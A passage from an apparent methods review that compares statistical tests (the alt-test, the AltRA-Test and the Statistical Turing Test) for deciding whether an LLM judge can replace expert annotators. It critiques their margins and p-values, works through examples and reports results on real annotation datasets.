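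The published z-scores don't follow from the formula either. Since μ and σ depend only on the experts, they should be the same for all 54 judges, and a higher kappa should always give a higher z-score. Yet Llama 3.1 8B has a kappa of 0.730 and a z-score of −2.73, while GPT-4o has a kappa of 0.728 and a z-score of −1.55. Llama 3.1 70B has a positive z-score (0.61) even though its kappa of 0.798 is below the human average of 0.801 that Han and colleagues report. They explain that the human figures change with the judge in the group, but the kappas between three experts on the same items cannot change when a fourth grader joins. The ranking by kappa is still informative, but the division into tiers is much less so and also depends on the cut-off, with 18 judges in the top tier at 0.5, 27 at 1 and 33 at 1.96.

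### The Statistical Turing Test

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, proposed a test of whether a judge can join a group of human annotators without a detectable change in the group's agreement. They call it a Statistical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to test whether a person can tell a machine from a human in conversation. It has four steps:

1. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for a panel of people.
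2. Replace one person's labels with the judge's, compute alpha again, and repeat for every person in the panel.
3. Repeat both calculations on many random resamples of the items, drawn with replacement. This technique, the bootstrap, estimates how much a result depends on the items that happened to be in the sample.
4. Test whether the average alpha of the mixed panels differs from the human alpha by less than a margin in either direction.

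The margin comes from a separate group of people who labelled the same items. It is the difference between the two groups' alphas, multiplied by a fraction that the evaluator chooses, such as 0.5 or 0.8. He and colleagues argue that this ties the margin to the variation that people already tolerate among themselves. The method also makes the margin erratic. Two groups with nearly equal alphas give a margin close to zero, which almost no judge could meet, while one careless group makes the margin wide.

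He and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4o mini with 100 items each from MovieLens, where people rate films from 1 to 5, and PolitiFact, where crowd workers judge the truth of political statements on a three-level scale. As a control, they also replaced people with random labels.

| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in the panel | 19 | 43 |
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, one person replaced by the judge | 0.199 | 0.100 |
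| Alpha, one person replaced by random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Margin (mean ± standard deviation over ten runs) | 0.025 ± 0.014 | 0.034 ± 0.030 |
| The judge's two p-values | 0.002 and 0.004 | 0.047 and 0.155 |
| The random labels' two p-values | 0.505 and <0.001 | 0.092 and <0.001 |

The judge has to pass two tests, each with its own p-value. One checks whether agreement falls too much, and the other whether it rises too much. GPT-4o mini passed on MovieLens but failed on PolitiFact, a failure that He et al. attribute to the difficulty of fact-checking. The model avoided the labels at either end of the scale, and they write that replacing people with it lowered the panel's reliability.

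The figures in the table suggest another reason why GPT-4o mini failed on PolitiFact: the test could not rule out that it made the panel agree too much. Random labels lowered agreement on both datasets, and both times they failed on the first p-value and passed on the second, so the first must be the one for losses in agreement. On PolitiFact, GPT-4o mini narrowly passed on the first, at 0.047, and failed on the second. The average alpha had risen slightly, from 0.098 to 0.100.

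On PolitiFact the random labels also came closer to passing than the judge did. Their worst p-value was 0.092, compared with 0.155 for the judge. They lowered alpha by only 0.008, about a quarter of the average margin. One reason is that a single bad member has little influence on a panel of 43. He et al. show mathematically that the effect of a replacement shrinks in proportion to the number of people, but they don't adjust the margin for it. Another reason is that these people hardly agreed in the first place, so random labels could reduce their agreement only slightly.

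The p-values have a more basic problem. The t-tests in the last step treat each bootstrap resample as a new observation, so the standard error shrinks as the number of resamples grows, even though resampling adds no data. Suppose the two average alphas are equal, the margin is 0.01, and the alphas have a standard deviation of 0.05 across resamples. With 50 resamples for each kind of panel, the p-value is about 0.16. With 500 resamples of the same labels, it is below 0.001. On MovieLens, the p-values tended to fall as He and colleagues increased the number of resamples, which they interpreted as a sign of greater stability. An evaluator can therefore turn a failure into a pass by drawing more resamples, as long as the average difference is inside the margin.

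The minimum of 80 items that He and colleagues recommend is also doubtful. They derive it from a sample-size formula with $z$, the value for the chosen confidence level, set to 0.95. For 95% confidence, $z$ should be 1.96, which would raise the minimum to about 340.

Even a better-designed equivalence test would reject a judge for raising the panel's agreement. The physicians split 2–1 on 18 of their 100 answers. Two of the three pairs of physicians disagree on each of those answers, so the average disagreement $D_o$ is 18 × ⅔ / 100 = 0.12. With the chance disagreement $D_e$ held at 0.35, as in the first example of alpha, the physicians' alpha is 0.66. The example also has two imaginary judges, both of which agree with the physicians whenever the physicians are unanimous.

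- One judge sides with the majority on all 18 disputed answers. When it replaces the dissenter, the panel becomes unanimous, which happens in a third of replacements. Average disagreement falls to 0.08 and alpha rises to 0.77.
- The other judge sides with the lone dissenter on all 18. Whichever physician it replaces, the panel still splits 2–1. Disagreement stays at 0.12 and alpha at 0.66.

An equivalence test with a margin of 0.05 would reject the judge that follows the majority and, given enough items, accept the one that always contradicts the majority. This makes sense for a researcher who wants to preserve the variety of human opinion, but an evaluator who wants one good label per item needs the opposite result.

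### The AltRA-Test

The AltRA-Test of Omar and colleagues also swaps the judge into the panel, but it tests for non-inferiority, so a judge cannot fail by raising agreement. It requires at least three human labels per item but no record of who gave which label. It can therefore be used where the alt-test cannot, such as on crowdsourcing platforms where each worker labels only a few items. The evaluator chooses a panel size $k$, normally 3, and a constant $c$ that sets the margin, and then proceeds as follows.

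1. Draw $N$ items with replacement from the $N$ items in the dataset.
2. For each drawn item, pick $k$ of its human labels at random. These form the human panel.
3. Copy the panel and replace one randomly chosen label with the judge's. This is the mixed panel.
4. Compute Krippendorff's alpha over all the human panels, $R_h$, and over all the mixed panels, $R_m$.
5. Compute the change in agreement plus the margin, $(R_m - R_h) + \varepsilon$.
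6. Repeat the whole procedure several hundred times and sort the results. The judge passes if the 5% quantile, the value that only 5% of the results fall below, is greater than zero.

For panels of three, the margin is $\varepsilon = c\,(1 - R_h)$. Omar and colleagues recommend $c$ = 0.1, a choice that depends on how much loss an evaluator can accept. The condition for a valid replacement is

$$R_m + c\,(1 - R_h) > R_h$$

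Subtracting both sides from 1 and rearranging gives

$$1 - R_m < (1 + c)(1 - R_h)$$

Here $1 - R$ is the panel's disagreement relative to chance, so the rule allows replacement to increase that disagreement by at most the fraction $c$, which is 10% by default. A panel of experts with an alpha of 0.90 may fall only to 0.89, while one with an alpha of 0.50 may fall to 0.45. A judge that labels at random can therefore pass when the human labels are also close to random.

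The 10% applies to the whole panel, one third of whose pairs do not involve the judge. If the judge uses each label about as often as the experts do, then for panels of three

$$\frac{1 - R_m}{1 - R_h} = 1 + \frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{D_{f}}{D_{h}} - 1\right)$$

where $D_f$ is the average disagreement between the judge and an expert, and $D_h$ the average disagreement between two experts. This follows from a more general formula that Omar and colleagues derive. To keep the ratio below 1.1, $D_f$ has to be less than 1.15 times $D_h$. With the default margin, then, a judge may disagree with experts up to 15% more often than they disagree with each other.

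The physicians disagree with each other on 12 answers in 100 on average, so the judge's limit is 13.8. The judge disagrees with them on 16, which exceeds the limit even before the test allows for uncertainty. Placing it in the panel increases the panel's disagreement by 22%. The same judge failed the alt-test with a margin of 0.1 but passed with 0.2.

One label out of $k$ has less influence in a larger panel, so Omar and colleagues multiply the margin by $3/k$. This correction, which the test by He and colleagues lacks, keeps the 15% limit the same for every panel size, provided again that the judge and the experts use the labels equally often.

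Omar and colleagues prove that, as the number of items grows, the chance of passing a judge whose loss is at least as large as the margin settles at 5% or less. Step 2 picks the labels afresh each time an item comes up, so the results in step 6 vary more than they would from sampling items alone. This extra variation lowers the 5% quantile and makes the test slightly stricter than necessary. Extra bootstrap resamples make the quantile more precise but don't make a pass more likely.

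Because the AltRA-Test pools the experts' labels, it compares the judge with a typical member of the pool, whereas the alt-test returns a separate result for each expert. An evaluator therefore cannot learn from the AltRA-Test that the judge is as good as C but much worse than A. Like the alt-test, it can also fail to detect a judge that does badly on disputed items. The imaginary judge that always sides with the lone dissenter leaves disagreement unchanged at 0.12, within a margin that extends to 0.132. With three experts, two labels and enough items, this judge would pass while contradicting the majority on every answer that the experts dispute.

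Omar and colleagues also built an equivalence version for studies of human disagreement. In their simulations with 200 items, switching to the equivalence decision rule and changing nothing else cut the pass rate from 98% to 3% for judges that were better than the humans. Equivalence is also harder to prove. With a slightly wider margin, $c$ = 0.125, simulated judges exactly as good as the humans passed only 36% of the time with 200 items and 52% with 300.

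### Simulated judges with known error rates

Real data rarely has gold labels against which to check whether a judge should have passed. Omar and colleagues therefore created artificial datasets in which they knew every item's true label and set the error rates themselves.

Each dataset has 600 items and four possible labels, some more common than others. Six simulated humans label every item. A grader gives the true label with probability $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ is its noise level, and otherwise draws a label at random in proportion to how common each label is. All humans in a dataset have the same noise level $\eta_h$, and the judge has its own, $\eta_f$. Both take the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which gives 25 combinations. The judge is better than the humans in ten, worse in ten and equal in five. Omar and colleagues ran the test 100 times for each combination.

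| Items | Better judges that pass |
|---|---|
| 100 | 88% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 200 | 98% |

Worse judges passed less than 5% of the time at every sample size, and about 1% of the time at 200 items. Tasks with only two labels, such as correct and incorrect, are harder because graders agree more often by chance. At 200 items with two labels, only 82% of better judges passed.

The figure for worse judges is an average over ten combinations, which hides a difference between them. In this noise model, two graders with noise levels $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ have an expected chance-corrected agreement of $(1 - \eta_1)(1 - \eta_2)$, because they agree beyond chance only when neither is guessing. We can use this formula to calculate how much a worse judge adds to the panel's disagreement. These are the four combinations in which the judge is only one step noisier than the humans.

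| Human noise | Judge noise | Growth in the panel's disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 9% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 6% |

In the last two rows the judge is worse than the humans but inside the 10% margin, so it is an acceptable replacement by the test's own standard. Omar and colleagues report that at 200 items the judge in the last row passed 8% of the time, the only worse judge to exceed 5%. They prove that any judge inside the margin almost certainly passes given enough items. So with a very large sample these two judges would almost always pass, and the average pass rate of the ten worse judges would approach 20%. The average in the simulations is low partly because the samples are too small to confirm that these two judges are inside the margin. An evaluator who does not want to accept a slightly worse judge has to choose a smaller $c$ and cannot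 rely on the 5%.

Omar and colleagues used the same simulated data to compare the AltRA-Test with the alt-test and a one-sided version of He and colleagues' test. They created the one-sided version because the original would reject many better judges by design. For each test, they tried a range of margins and recorded how many better and worse judges passed. When fewer than 5% of worse judges passed, the AltRA-Test accepted more of the better ones than either of the other tests. The difference was largest with few items and small at 300. Omar and colleagues suggest that the AltRA-Test makes better use of scarce labels because it pools them into one statistic, whereas the alt-test splits them among several experts.

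The people who ran this comparison also designed the winning test, chose the noise model and used that model to set the default margin. They include all three creators of the alt-test, so they are unlikely to have been deliberately unfair to it, but no independent researcher took part in the comparison.

The noise model also favours any test based on agreement. It assumes that every item has one true label, all items are equally hard, and graders make errors independently. A judge's expected agreement with the humans then rises exactly in step with its accuracy, so a test that measures agreement well also measures accuracy well. The simulations don't show how often this holds for real experts.

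Omar and colleagues relaxed some of the assumptions. Giving each human a personal leaning towards certain labels changed little. In another variant, each item had one tempting wrong label, which graders picked in half of their errors. The table gives the pass rates at 200 items, with each test at a fixed margin (0.1 for the alt-test).

| | Humans and judge tempted: worse judges | Humans and judge tempted: better judges | Only humans tempted: worse judges | Only humans tempted: better judges |
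|---|---|---|---|---|
| AltRA-Test | 2% | 100% | 2% | 91% |
| Alt-test | 1% | 98% | 18% | 90% |
| One-sided Statistical Turing Test | 7% | 97% | 9% | 91% |

When only the humans are tempted, about one in ten of the better judges fails because it doesn't make the same mistakes they do. The AltRA-Test is the only one of the three that passes fewer than 5% of worse judges in both cases. This is still a mild form of shared error, because the graders are tempted towards the same wrong label but make their mistakes on different items. Experts who follow the same flawed guideline make mistakes on the same items, and a judge trained on texts that repeat the guideline would agree with them.

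## How much worse than an expert may the judge be?

An evaluator who runs a replacement test has to choose a margin, which is how much agreement to give up in return for cheaper labels. No universal agreement figure can replace the margin, because experts agree far more on some tasks than on others. Measuring the gap between the judge and the experts doesn't determine how large a gap is acceptable.

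### Margins by type of grader

For the alt-test, Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 for expert human graders, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as undergraduates or trained workers, and 0.1 for crowd workers. If the graders agree poorly, they advise a margin of 0.1 or less and more items. They accept any other value that a researcher can reasonably justify.

Part of their reasoning is that experts are expensive, hard to find and sometimes need long training, so replacing them with a judge saves enough for the evaluator to accept a larger loss in quality. Replacing crowd workers on a simple task saves much less.

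They also expect experts to be more reliable, and a wide margin is dangerous when graders are unreliable. Suppose two labels are equally common and the judge flips a coin, so it agrees with each expert on 50% of items. If three experts agree with each other on 90% of items, the coin's shortfall is 0.4, far outside the recommended margins. If they agree on less than 70% (a kappa below 0.4), the shortfall is less than 0.2 and the coin passes at the expert margin, given enough items. For example, three experts who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of items. With only about 120 items, the coin would then have an 80% chance of beating any one expert at a margin of 0.2, before the correction for multiple tests.

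One objection to basing the margin on cost is that some tasks need experts because mistakes are serious, so labels cost more where errors do more harm. In one dataset that Calderon and colleagues used, experts assessed the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, so the margin was 0.2. In another, crowd workers labelled restaurant reviews, so it was 0.1. A judge could therefore fall twice as far short of the human annotators when assessing support for vulnerable teenagers as when labelling restaurant reviews.

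Calderon and colleagues say the choice of margin can also depend on how serious mistakes would be and how central the judge's labels are to the study, and they suggest requiring a higher winning rate when the stakes are high. But their rule of thumb depends only on who the graders are, so an evaluator who is worried about errors has to override it.

Requiring a higher winning rate also does not replace the need for a smaller margin. If the judge has to win against all three physicians instead of two, it can no longer pass by matching only the weaker ones. But at a margin of 0.2, a judge that falls 0.15 short of every physician still passes, given enough items.

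### How often the margin decides the verdict

Calderon and colleagues varied the margin for four models on their ten datasets. With a margin above 0.3, every model passed on every dataset, except on one dataset of summary ratings and for one model on the descriptions of abstract shapes. With a margin below 0.05, every model failed on every dataset except one of star ratings for restaurants. Between those values, whether a model passed often depended on the margin, and all three recommended margins lie in that range.

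Calderon and colleagues derived their guidelines partly from this analysis. The range shows which margins separated the models of 2024, and it would be lower if better models were tested the same way. It is not evidence of how much loss an evaluator can accept.

A difference of 0.01 in the margin can decide whether a judge passes. The physicians' judge, which failed the alt-test at a margin of 0.1 and passed at 0.2, still fails at 0.11 but passes at 0.12. No argument about the price or skill of physicians could be precise enough to justify choosing one of those two margins over the other.

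Evaluators may also prefer a wide margin because it requires fewer labelled items. When Calderon and colleagues tested the best model on each dataset with a margin of 0.2, it usually passed with fewer than 100 items, and half the time with fewer than 50. With a margin of 0.1, it typically needed twice as many, between 100 and 150, and on three datasets it never passed. In their simulations, a judge exactly as noisy as the humans passed at 0.2 with fewer than 50 items but did not pass at margins below 0.1. A team with 50 labelled items may therefore choose 0.2 because it is the only margin at which a good judge is likely to pass.

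### A margin that follows the experts' disagreement

The AltRA-Test allows the panel's disagreement to grow by a fixed proportion, $c$, so the loss it permits depends on how well the experts agree. The limits below are for the default $c$ = 0.1 and panels of three.

| Experts' alpha | Largest allowed loss | Lowest alpha for the mixed panel | Loss as a share of the experts' alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
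| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 40% |

This is the reverse of the alt-test's advice, which sets the widest margin for reliable experts. Omar and colleagues argue that replacement should preserve high agreement where a task is well defined, and that harder or more subjective tasks call for more leeway because agreement fluctuates more. As the last column shows, at an alpha of 0.2 that leeway means a judge is allowed to reduce the experts' already small agreement beyond chance by 40%.

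When experts agree even less, a judge that guesses at random can pass. If it uses the labels as often as the experts do, only one of the three pairs in a mixed panel agrees beyond chance, so alpha falls to a third of the experts' alpha. That drop is within the default margin when the experts' alpha is below about 0.13. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random judge never passed when human alpha was between 0.1 and 0.2. It passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, which leaves some room for error.

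Omar and colleagues used their simulated judges to choose the default value of $c$. The share of better judges that passed rose steeply as they raised $c$ to 0.1 and changed little after that. The share of worse judges that passed was about 1% up to $c$ = 0.1 and reached 5% near 0.135. They therefore settled on 0.1, which also kept the share of worse judges that passed below 5% when they changed the distribution of labels or the number of items. But when they replaced alpha with root mean squared error, 9% of worse judges passed, so that measure needs a smaller $c$.

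This calibration depends on which worse judges the simulation contains. If their noise levels had been less than 0.1 apart, more of them would have fallen inside the margin. For example, a judge with a noise level of 0.25 adds only about 7% to the disagreement of a panel of humans whose noise level is 0.2.

The calibration also doesn't account for how harmful errors are. Omar and colleagues suggest that researchers with few items could calibrate a larger $c$ for their sample size, since this would let more good judges pass but still few bad ones. But $c$ is also the largest loss that the evaluator accepts, and having few items is not a reason to accept a larger loss.

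The Statistical Turing Test multiplies the gap between two human groups' alphas by a fraction, but it has no default value for that fraction. Omar and colleagues note that He and colleagues present several values without recommending one. The gap measures how much agreement varies when different people do the same task. It doesn't determine how much of that variation an evaluator should tolerate from a judge, so someone has to choose the fraction on other grounds. Omar and colleagues used 0.5 on real data.

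### Acceptance rules for essay-scoring software

Testing organisations faced the same question before language models, because they use software to score essays. *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012) sets out rules from the Educational Testing Service, which develops tests such as the GRE. The weighted kappa between the software and a human scorer must be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the weighted kappa between two human scorers. This measure penalises disagreements in proportion to the square of the distance between the two scores.

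The two rules catch different failures. On one question set in the *PersonalAI 2.0* study, the judge had a kappa of 0.73 and the human graders reached 0.93. That judge would clear the floor of 0.70 but fail the other rule, because its kappa is 0.20 below that of the human graders.

The next table compares the rules by the lowest agreement with an expert that each allows a judge to have. It assumes three equally good experts and two equally common labels, and ignores sampling error. A coin flip would score 50% in every row.

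| Experts' kappa | Experts agree on | Alt-test, margin 0.2 | Alt-test, margin 0.1 | AltRA-Test, $c$ = 0.1 | Essay-scoring rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 75% | 85% | 94.3% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 70% | 80% | 88.5% | 85% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 77.0% | 85% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 50% | 60% | 65.5% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 54.0% | 85% |

When experts agree well, the alt-test's recommended margin is the most lenient. In the top row, it allows a judge to disagree with the experts five times as often as the experts disagree with each other. The essay-scoring rules allow twice as often, and the AltRA-Test only 15% more often.

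When experts agree poorly, the essay-scoring rules become the strictest, because their floor of 0.70 is fixed. In the lower rows, a judge can meet that floor only by agreeing with the experts more than they agree with each other. A very accurate judge can do this unless the experts' agreement is too low. If graders make errors independently, a judge that never errs has a kappa with each expert equal to the square root of the experts' kappa with each other, so even that judge fails when the experts' kappa is below 0.49. This is a sensible result for a testing organisation, which should improve its human scoring before automating it.

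### Fixing the margin from the cost of a wrong grade

The alt-test's rule of thumb starts from the price of labels, and the objection to it starts from the price of errors. A break-even calculation combines the two. If the judge saves an amount $s$ on each item and a wrong grade does damage worth $L$, the savings cover the damage as long as the judge's extra errors per item, compared with an expert, stay below

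$$e = \frac{s}{L}$$

If a wrong grade costs as much as 20 expert labels and the judge is almost free, the judge can make up to five more errors per 100 items than an expert before the cost of those errors exceeds the savings. This limit rises with the cost of expert labels and falls with the cost of errors, so it may be high or low when both are expensive.

The replacement tests measure agreement, so the evaluator has to convert errors into agreement. Suppose there are two labels, the experts are equally accurate and graders make errors independently. Each extra error by the judge loses an agreement where the expert is right and gains one where the expert is wrong. If the experts agree with each other on a share $p$ of items, the resulting shortfall is

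$$d = e\sqrt{2p - 1}$$

This also gives a better reason for narrower margins when agreement is low. At 88% agreement, five extra errors per 100 items reduce the judge's agreement by 4.4 percentage points. At 68% agreement, they reduce it by only 3 points, so the same margin would allow more errors.

The three physicians agree on 88% of answers, and each would be wrong on about 6%. If the judge replaces all three, the recommended margins imply the following limits.

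| Rule | Allowed shortfall in agreement | Extra wrong grades per 100 | Break-even cost of a wrong grade, in expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-test, margin 0.2 | 0.20 | 23 | 4 |
| Alt-test, margin 0.1 | 0.10 | 11 | 9 |
| AltRA-Test, $c$ = 0.1 | 0.018 | 2 | 48 |

The recommended margin for experts is therefore justified only if avoiding a wrong grade is worth no more than about four physician's labels. That may be true for a rough comparison of two chatbots, but it is hard to believe for a decision about whether a chatbot is safe to give to patients.

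An evaluator can fix a margin in these steps.

1. Decide which job the judge will do. In a majority vote with A and B, its errors matter only on the 12 answers in 100 where they split, so the same savings can justify about eight times as many errors as when it replaces all three physicians. This assumes that the judge is no worse on disputed answers than on the others. If it is worse there, the allowance shrinks.

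2. Estimate the cost of a wrong grade in units of expert labels. Passing a harmful answer may cost far more than rejecting a good one, whereas plain agreement counts both errors equally. Calderon and colleagues allow the evaluator to change the alignment score so that particular labels carry more weight, as a test for hate speech might require.

3. Divide the savings per item by that cost to get the number of extra errors that the evaluator can accept.

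4. Measure the experts' agreement before looking at any of the judge's labels, and convert the errors into a margin. For the physicians, five extra errors per 100 answers become a margin of 0.044 in the alt-test, or $c$ = 0.24 in the AltRA-Test if the judge uses each label about as often as they do. If the experts' alpha is below 0.2, they need clearer guidelines or better training before a replacement test is worth running.

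5. Work out how many items the margin requires. If the judge is exactly as good as the physicians and its wins and losses vary about as much as in the worked example, it needs about 105 items for an 80% chance of winning against one of them at a margin of 0.1, even at the second of the three corrected thresholds. At 0.044 it needs about 550. An evaluator who can afford only 100 items cannot show that the judge meets the narrower margin, and should not widen the margin to get a pass.

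6. Write down the margin, the required winning rate, the number of items and the reasons for them, and only then compare the judge with the experts. Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to publish their reasons for the margin along with the human graders' agreement. It would also help to publish the smallest margin at which the judge passes, which is about 0.114 for the physicians' judge, because a reader who faces different costs could then reach a different verdict from the same data.

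## What have the tests found on real annotation data?

The alt-test and AltRA-Test papers each applied their test to a large collection of existing datasets. In both, the result depended heavily on the task, and judges rarely passed the test on the datasets known to have expert graders.

### Ten datasets and six models from 2024

Calderon and colleagues tested six models that newer ones have since overtaken: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 and Mistral v3. They set the margin by type of grader, following their own rule of thumb. In the first round, the prompt (the model's instructions) explained the task but gave no labelled examples. Llama and Mistral could not process images, so the researchers tested only the other four models on the two image datasets, Lesion and KiloGram.

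| Dataset | Task | Graders | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Rate summaries on four aspects | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Compare two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Assess emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
| Lesion | Score features of skin lesions | 6 skilled annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
| 10k Prompts | Rate the quality of prompts | 13 skilled annotators | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
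| Framing | Answer yes/no questions about climate articles | 4 skilled annotators | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| WAX | Name the relation between two words | 8 crowd workers | 0.1 | 2 of 6 |
| KiloGram | Describe abstract shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.1 | 1 of 4 |
| CEBaB-A | Label sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-S | Infer a review's star rating | 10 crowd workers | 0.1 | 6 of 6 |

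Of the 56 model-dataset pairs, 25 passed. Only 2 of 18 passed on the three expert-graded datasets, compared with 23 of 38 on the others, even though the margin for experts was the widest. These three are also the only datasets on which even the best model never passed at a margin of 0.1.

Pairs of experts gave the same label on 66% of items in MT-Bench and 69% in LGBTeen, whereas skilled annotators agreed on 79% in Framing and crowd workers on 86% in CEBaB-A. High agreement among the experts therefore can't have made the test unusually hard to pass. It seems more likely that the tasks researchers hire experts for are also harder for models, but three datasets are too few to be sure. MT-Bench is also the smallest of the ten datasets, with about 82 items per expert and usually two labels per item, so a judge only slightly worse than its experts could fail there for lack of data.

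Calderon and colleagues then tried three other ways of getting labels from the models on five of the datasets. They gave the model four randomly chosen items with their majority labels, asked it to reason step by step before answering, or took the majority label from several models and prompts. To imitate a small study, they averaged the winning rate over 100 draws of three graders and 100 items each. The table shows how the four examples affected this average on the expert-graded datasets, where 0.5 or more counts as a pass.

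| Average winning rate | SummEval: no examples | SummEval: four examples | LGBTeen: no examples | LGBTeen: four examples | MT-Bench: no examples | MT-Bench: four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

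Two judges passed on SummEval when given examples. Calderon and colleagues attribute this to the examples bringing the models' scores closer to the experts' distribution, meaning how often the experts gave each score. That alone would not make a model better at telling good summaries from bad ones. But GPT-4o mini's correlation with the human ratings also rose, from 0.49 to 0.60, and raising all its scores by the same amount would not improve the correlation. The model therefore probably did get somewhat better at judging which summaries were good.

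On LGBTeen, the same four-example method took GPT-4o from passing to clearly failing, and Gemini 1.5 Flash from failing to passing. Step-by-step reasoning made performance worse in 45% of cases, although it gave GPT-4o the best result of any judge on MT-Bench, a winning rate of 0.40. A pass therefore applies only to the combination of model and prompt that was tested, and an evaluator who changes the prompt has to test the judge again. When all the methods are counted, at least one judge passed on every dataset except MT-Bench.

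### Results by aspect

Several of these datasets combine different questions about the same material, and a judge may do well on some and badly on others. On Lesion, all four models passed the test on questions about colour, such as how many colours a skin lesion has or whether it has a bluish glow. They struggled with questions about shape, such as whether the lesion is asymmetrical or has an irregular border. An evaluator who looked only at the combined result would have accepted Gemini 1.5 Pro, which won against all six annotators, without learning which of its scores to trust.

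The experts who annotated the LGBTeen dataset assessed ten aspects of a chatbot's support. Every model passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on five other aspects, and none passed on the remaining four. Calderon and colleagues note that the models tended to fail on aspects that required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context, such as "Mental" and "Completeness". GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini both passed on the dataset as a whole, but neither would have been an acceptable replacement for the experts on the four aspects where every model failed.

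Part of the difference may come from sample size. Each LGBTeen expert labelled about 640 items, so if the aspects were evenly represented, a test on one aspect had only about 64 items per expert. A judge can fail on 64 items and pass on 640 even if its labels are equally good in both tests. Sample size does not explain why all the models passed on sensitivity, which presumably had just as few items.

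SummEval had plenty of data, with three experts rating each of its 1,600 summaries. No model passed on the dataset as a whole when given no examples, but most passed on coherence and relevance, so the combined result understated how well they did on those two. Most failed on fluency and consistency. Mistral passed on consistency, even though its ratings had the lowest correlation with the humans', because its scores were as skewed as theirs.

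### Twenty datasets and eighteen newer models

Omar and colleagues ran the AltRA-Test on 20 datasets: 12 of text, five of images, two of audio and one of video. Seven of their 18 models are commercial, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, and the other 11 are small open models. Not every model accepts every kind of input, so the team tested 201 pairs of model and dataset, using 300 items per dataset and the default margin of *c* = 0.1.

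With the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, 71 of the 201 pairings passed (35%). With each judge's best prompt, 95 passed (47%), but this counts a pass with any of up to five prompting methods, so a borderline judge had several chances on the same items. When Omar and colleagues used one method throughout, between 71 and 83 pairings passed, depending on the method. The most passed when they asked each model in three ways and took the majority label. An evaluator who wants to try several prompts can avoid giving a judge extra chances by choosing the prompt on other items and then running the test once.

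Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite passed on 14 each. GPT-5.6 Luna passed on 9 of 17 and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17, no better than Gemma 3 12B, an open model small enough to run on a single graphics card.

Some of these passes mean little, because on five of the datasets the human labels had an alpha below 0.2, the minimum Omar and colleagues recommend for the test. Those datasets account for 39 of the 201 pairings. On SOMOS, where people rate the quality of synthetic speech, the human alpha was only 0.05, and all seven judges passed with their best prompts. In the simulations, even random labels sometimes passed when people agreed so little. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on all five of these datasets and on 11 of the other 15.

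No judge passed on four datasets: Loneliness (how lonely a writer seems), Persuasion (how persuasive an argument is), Measuring-Hate-Speech, and Flickr8k-Expert (how well a caption fits a photograph). The judges failed by a wide margin on Loneliness, where the three annotators had an alpha of 0.90. Replacing one of them with the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro with examples, lowered alpha to 0.69.

On Persuasion, some of the strongest models did worse than random guessing. The human alpha was 0.31, and random guesses that used each rating as often as people do would have cut it to about 0.10. With the default prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered it to 0.06 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to 0.01. A judge can do worse than random guessing if it uses the scale differently from people, for instance by rating almost every argument as more persuasive than they do. Rescaling its ratings might then help more than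 switching to a stronger model.

Human agreement alone doesn't predict whether judges will pass. Human annotators had an alpha of 0.72 on both CEBaB's star ratings and ConvAbuse, a dataset about abusive messages to chatbots. With their best prompts, all 11 judges passed on CEBaB, including a Llama model with only three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but only three passed on ConvAbuse.

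The judge raised the panel's agreement in 49 of the 71 passes with the default prompt. Omar and colleagues suggest that such a judge is a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. This is true only if the annotators' shared judgement is right.

### Expert graders in the newer study

Omar and colleagues do not list the graders' expertise for each dataset, but experts graded at least two of them, SummEval, which the alt-test study also used, and Flickr8k-Expert, as its name indicates. Even with their best prompts, only two of the 11 judges passed on SummEval (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash), and none of the ten judges passed on Flickr8k-Expert. Across these two datasets, 2 of 21 judge-dataset pairings passed, compared with 93 of 180 on the other datasets.

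Some failures on Flickr8k-Expert were very narrow. The experts' alpha was 0.87, so the default margin allowed a fall of only 0.013. Gemini 3.7 Flash lowered alpha to 0.85 and failed, but an evaluator might well accept that loss in exchange for cheaper labels. On SummEval, the experts' alpha was 0.60 and the margin was three times as wide, but GPT-5.6 Terra still failed. Its best result lowered alpha to 0.56.

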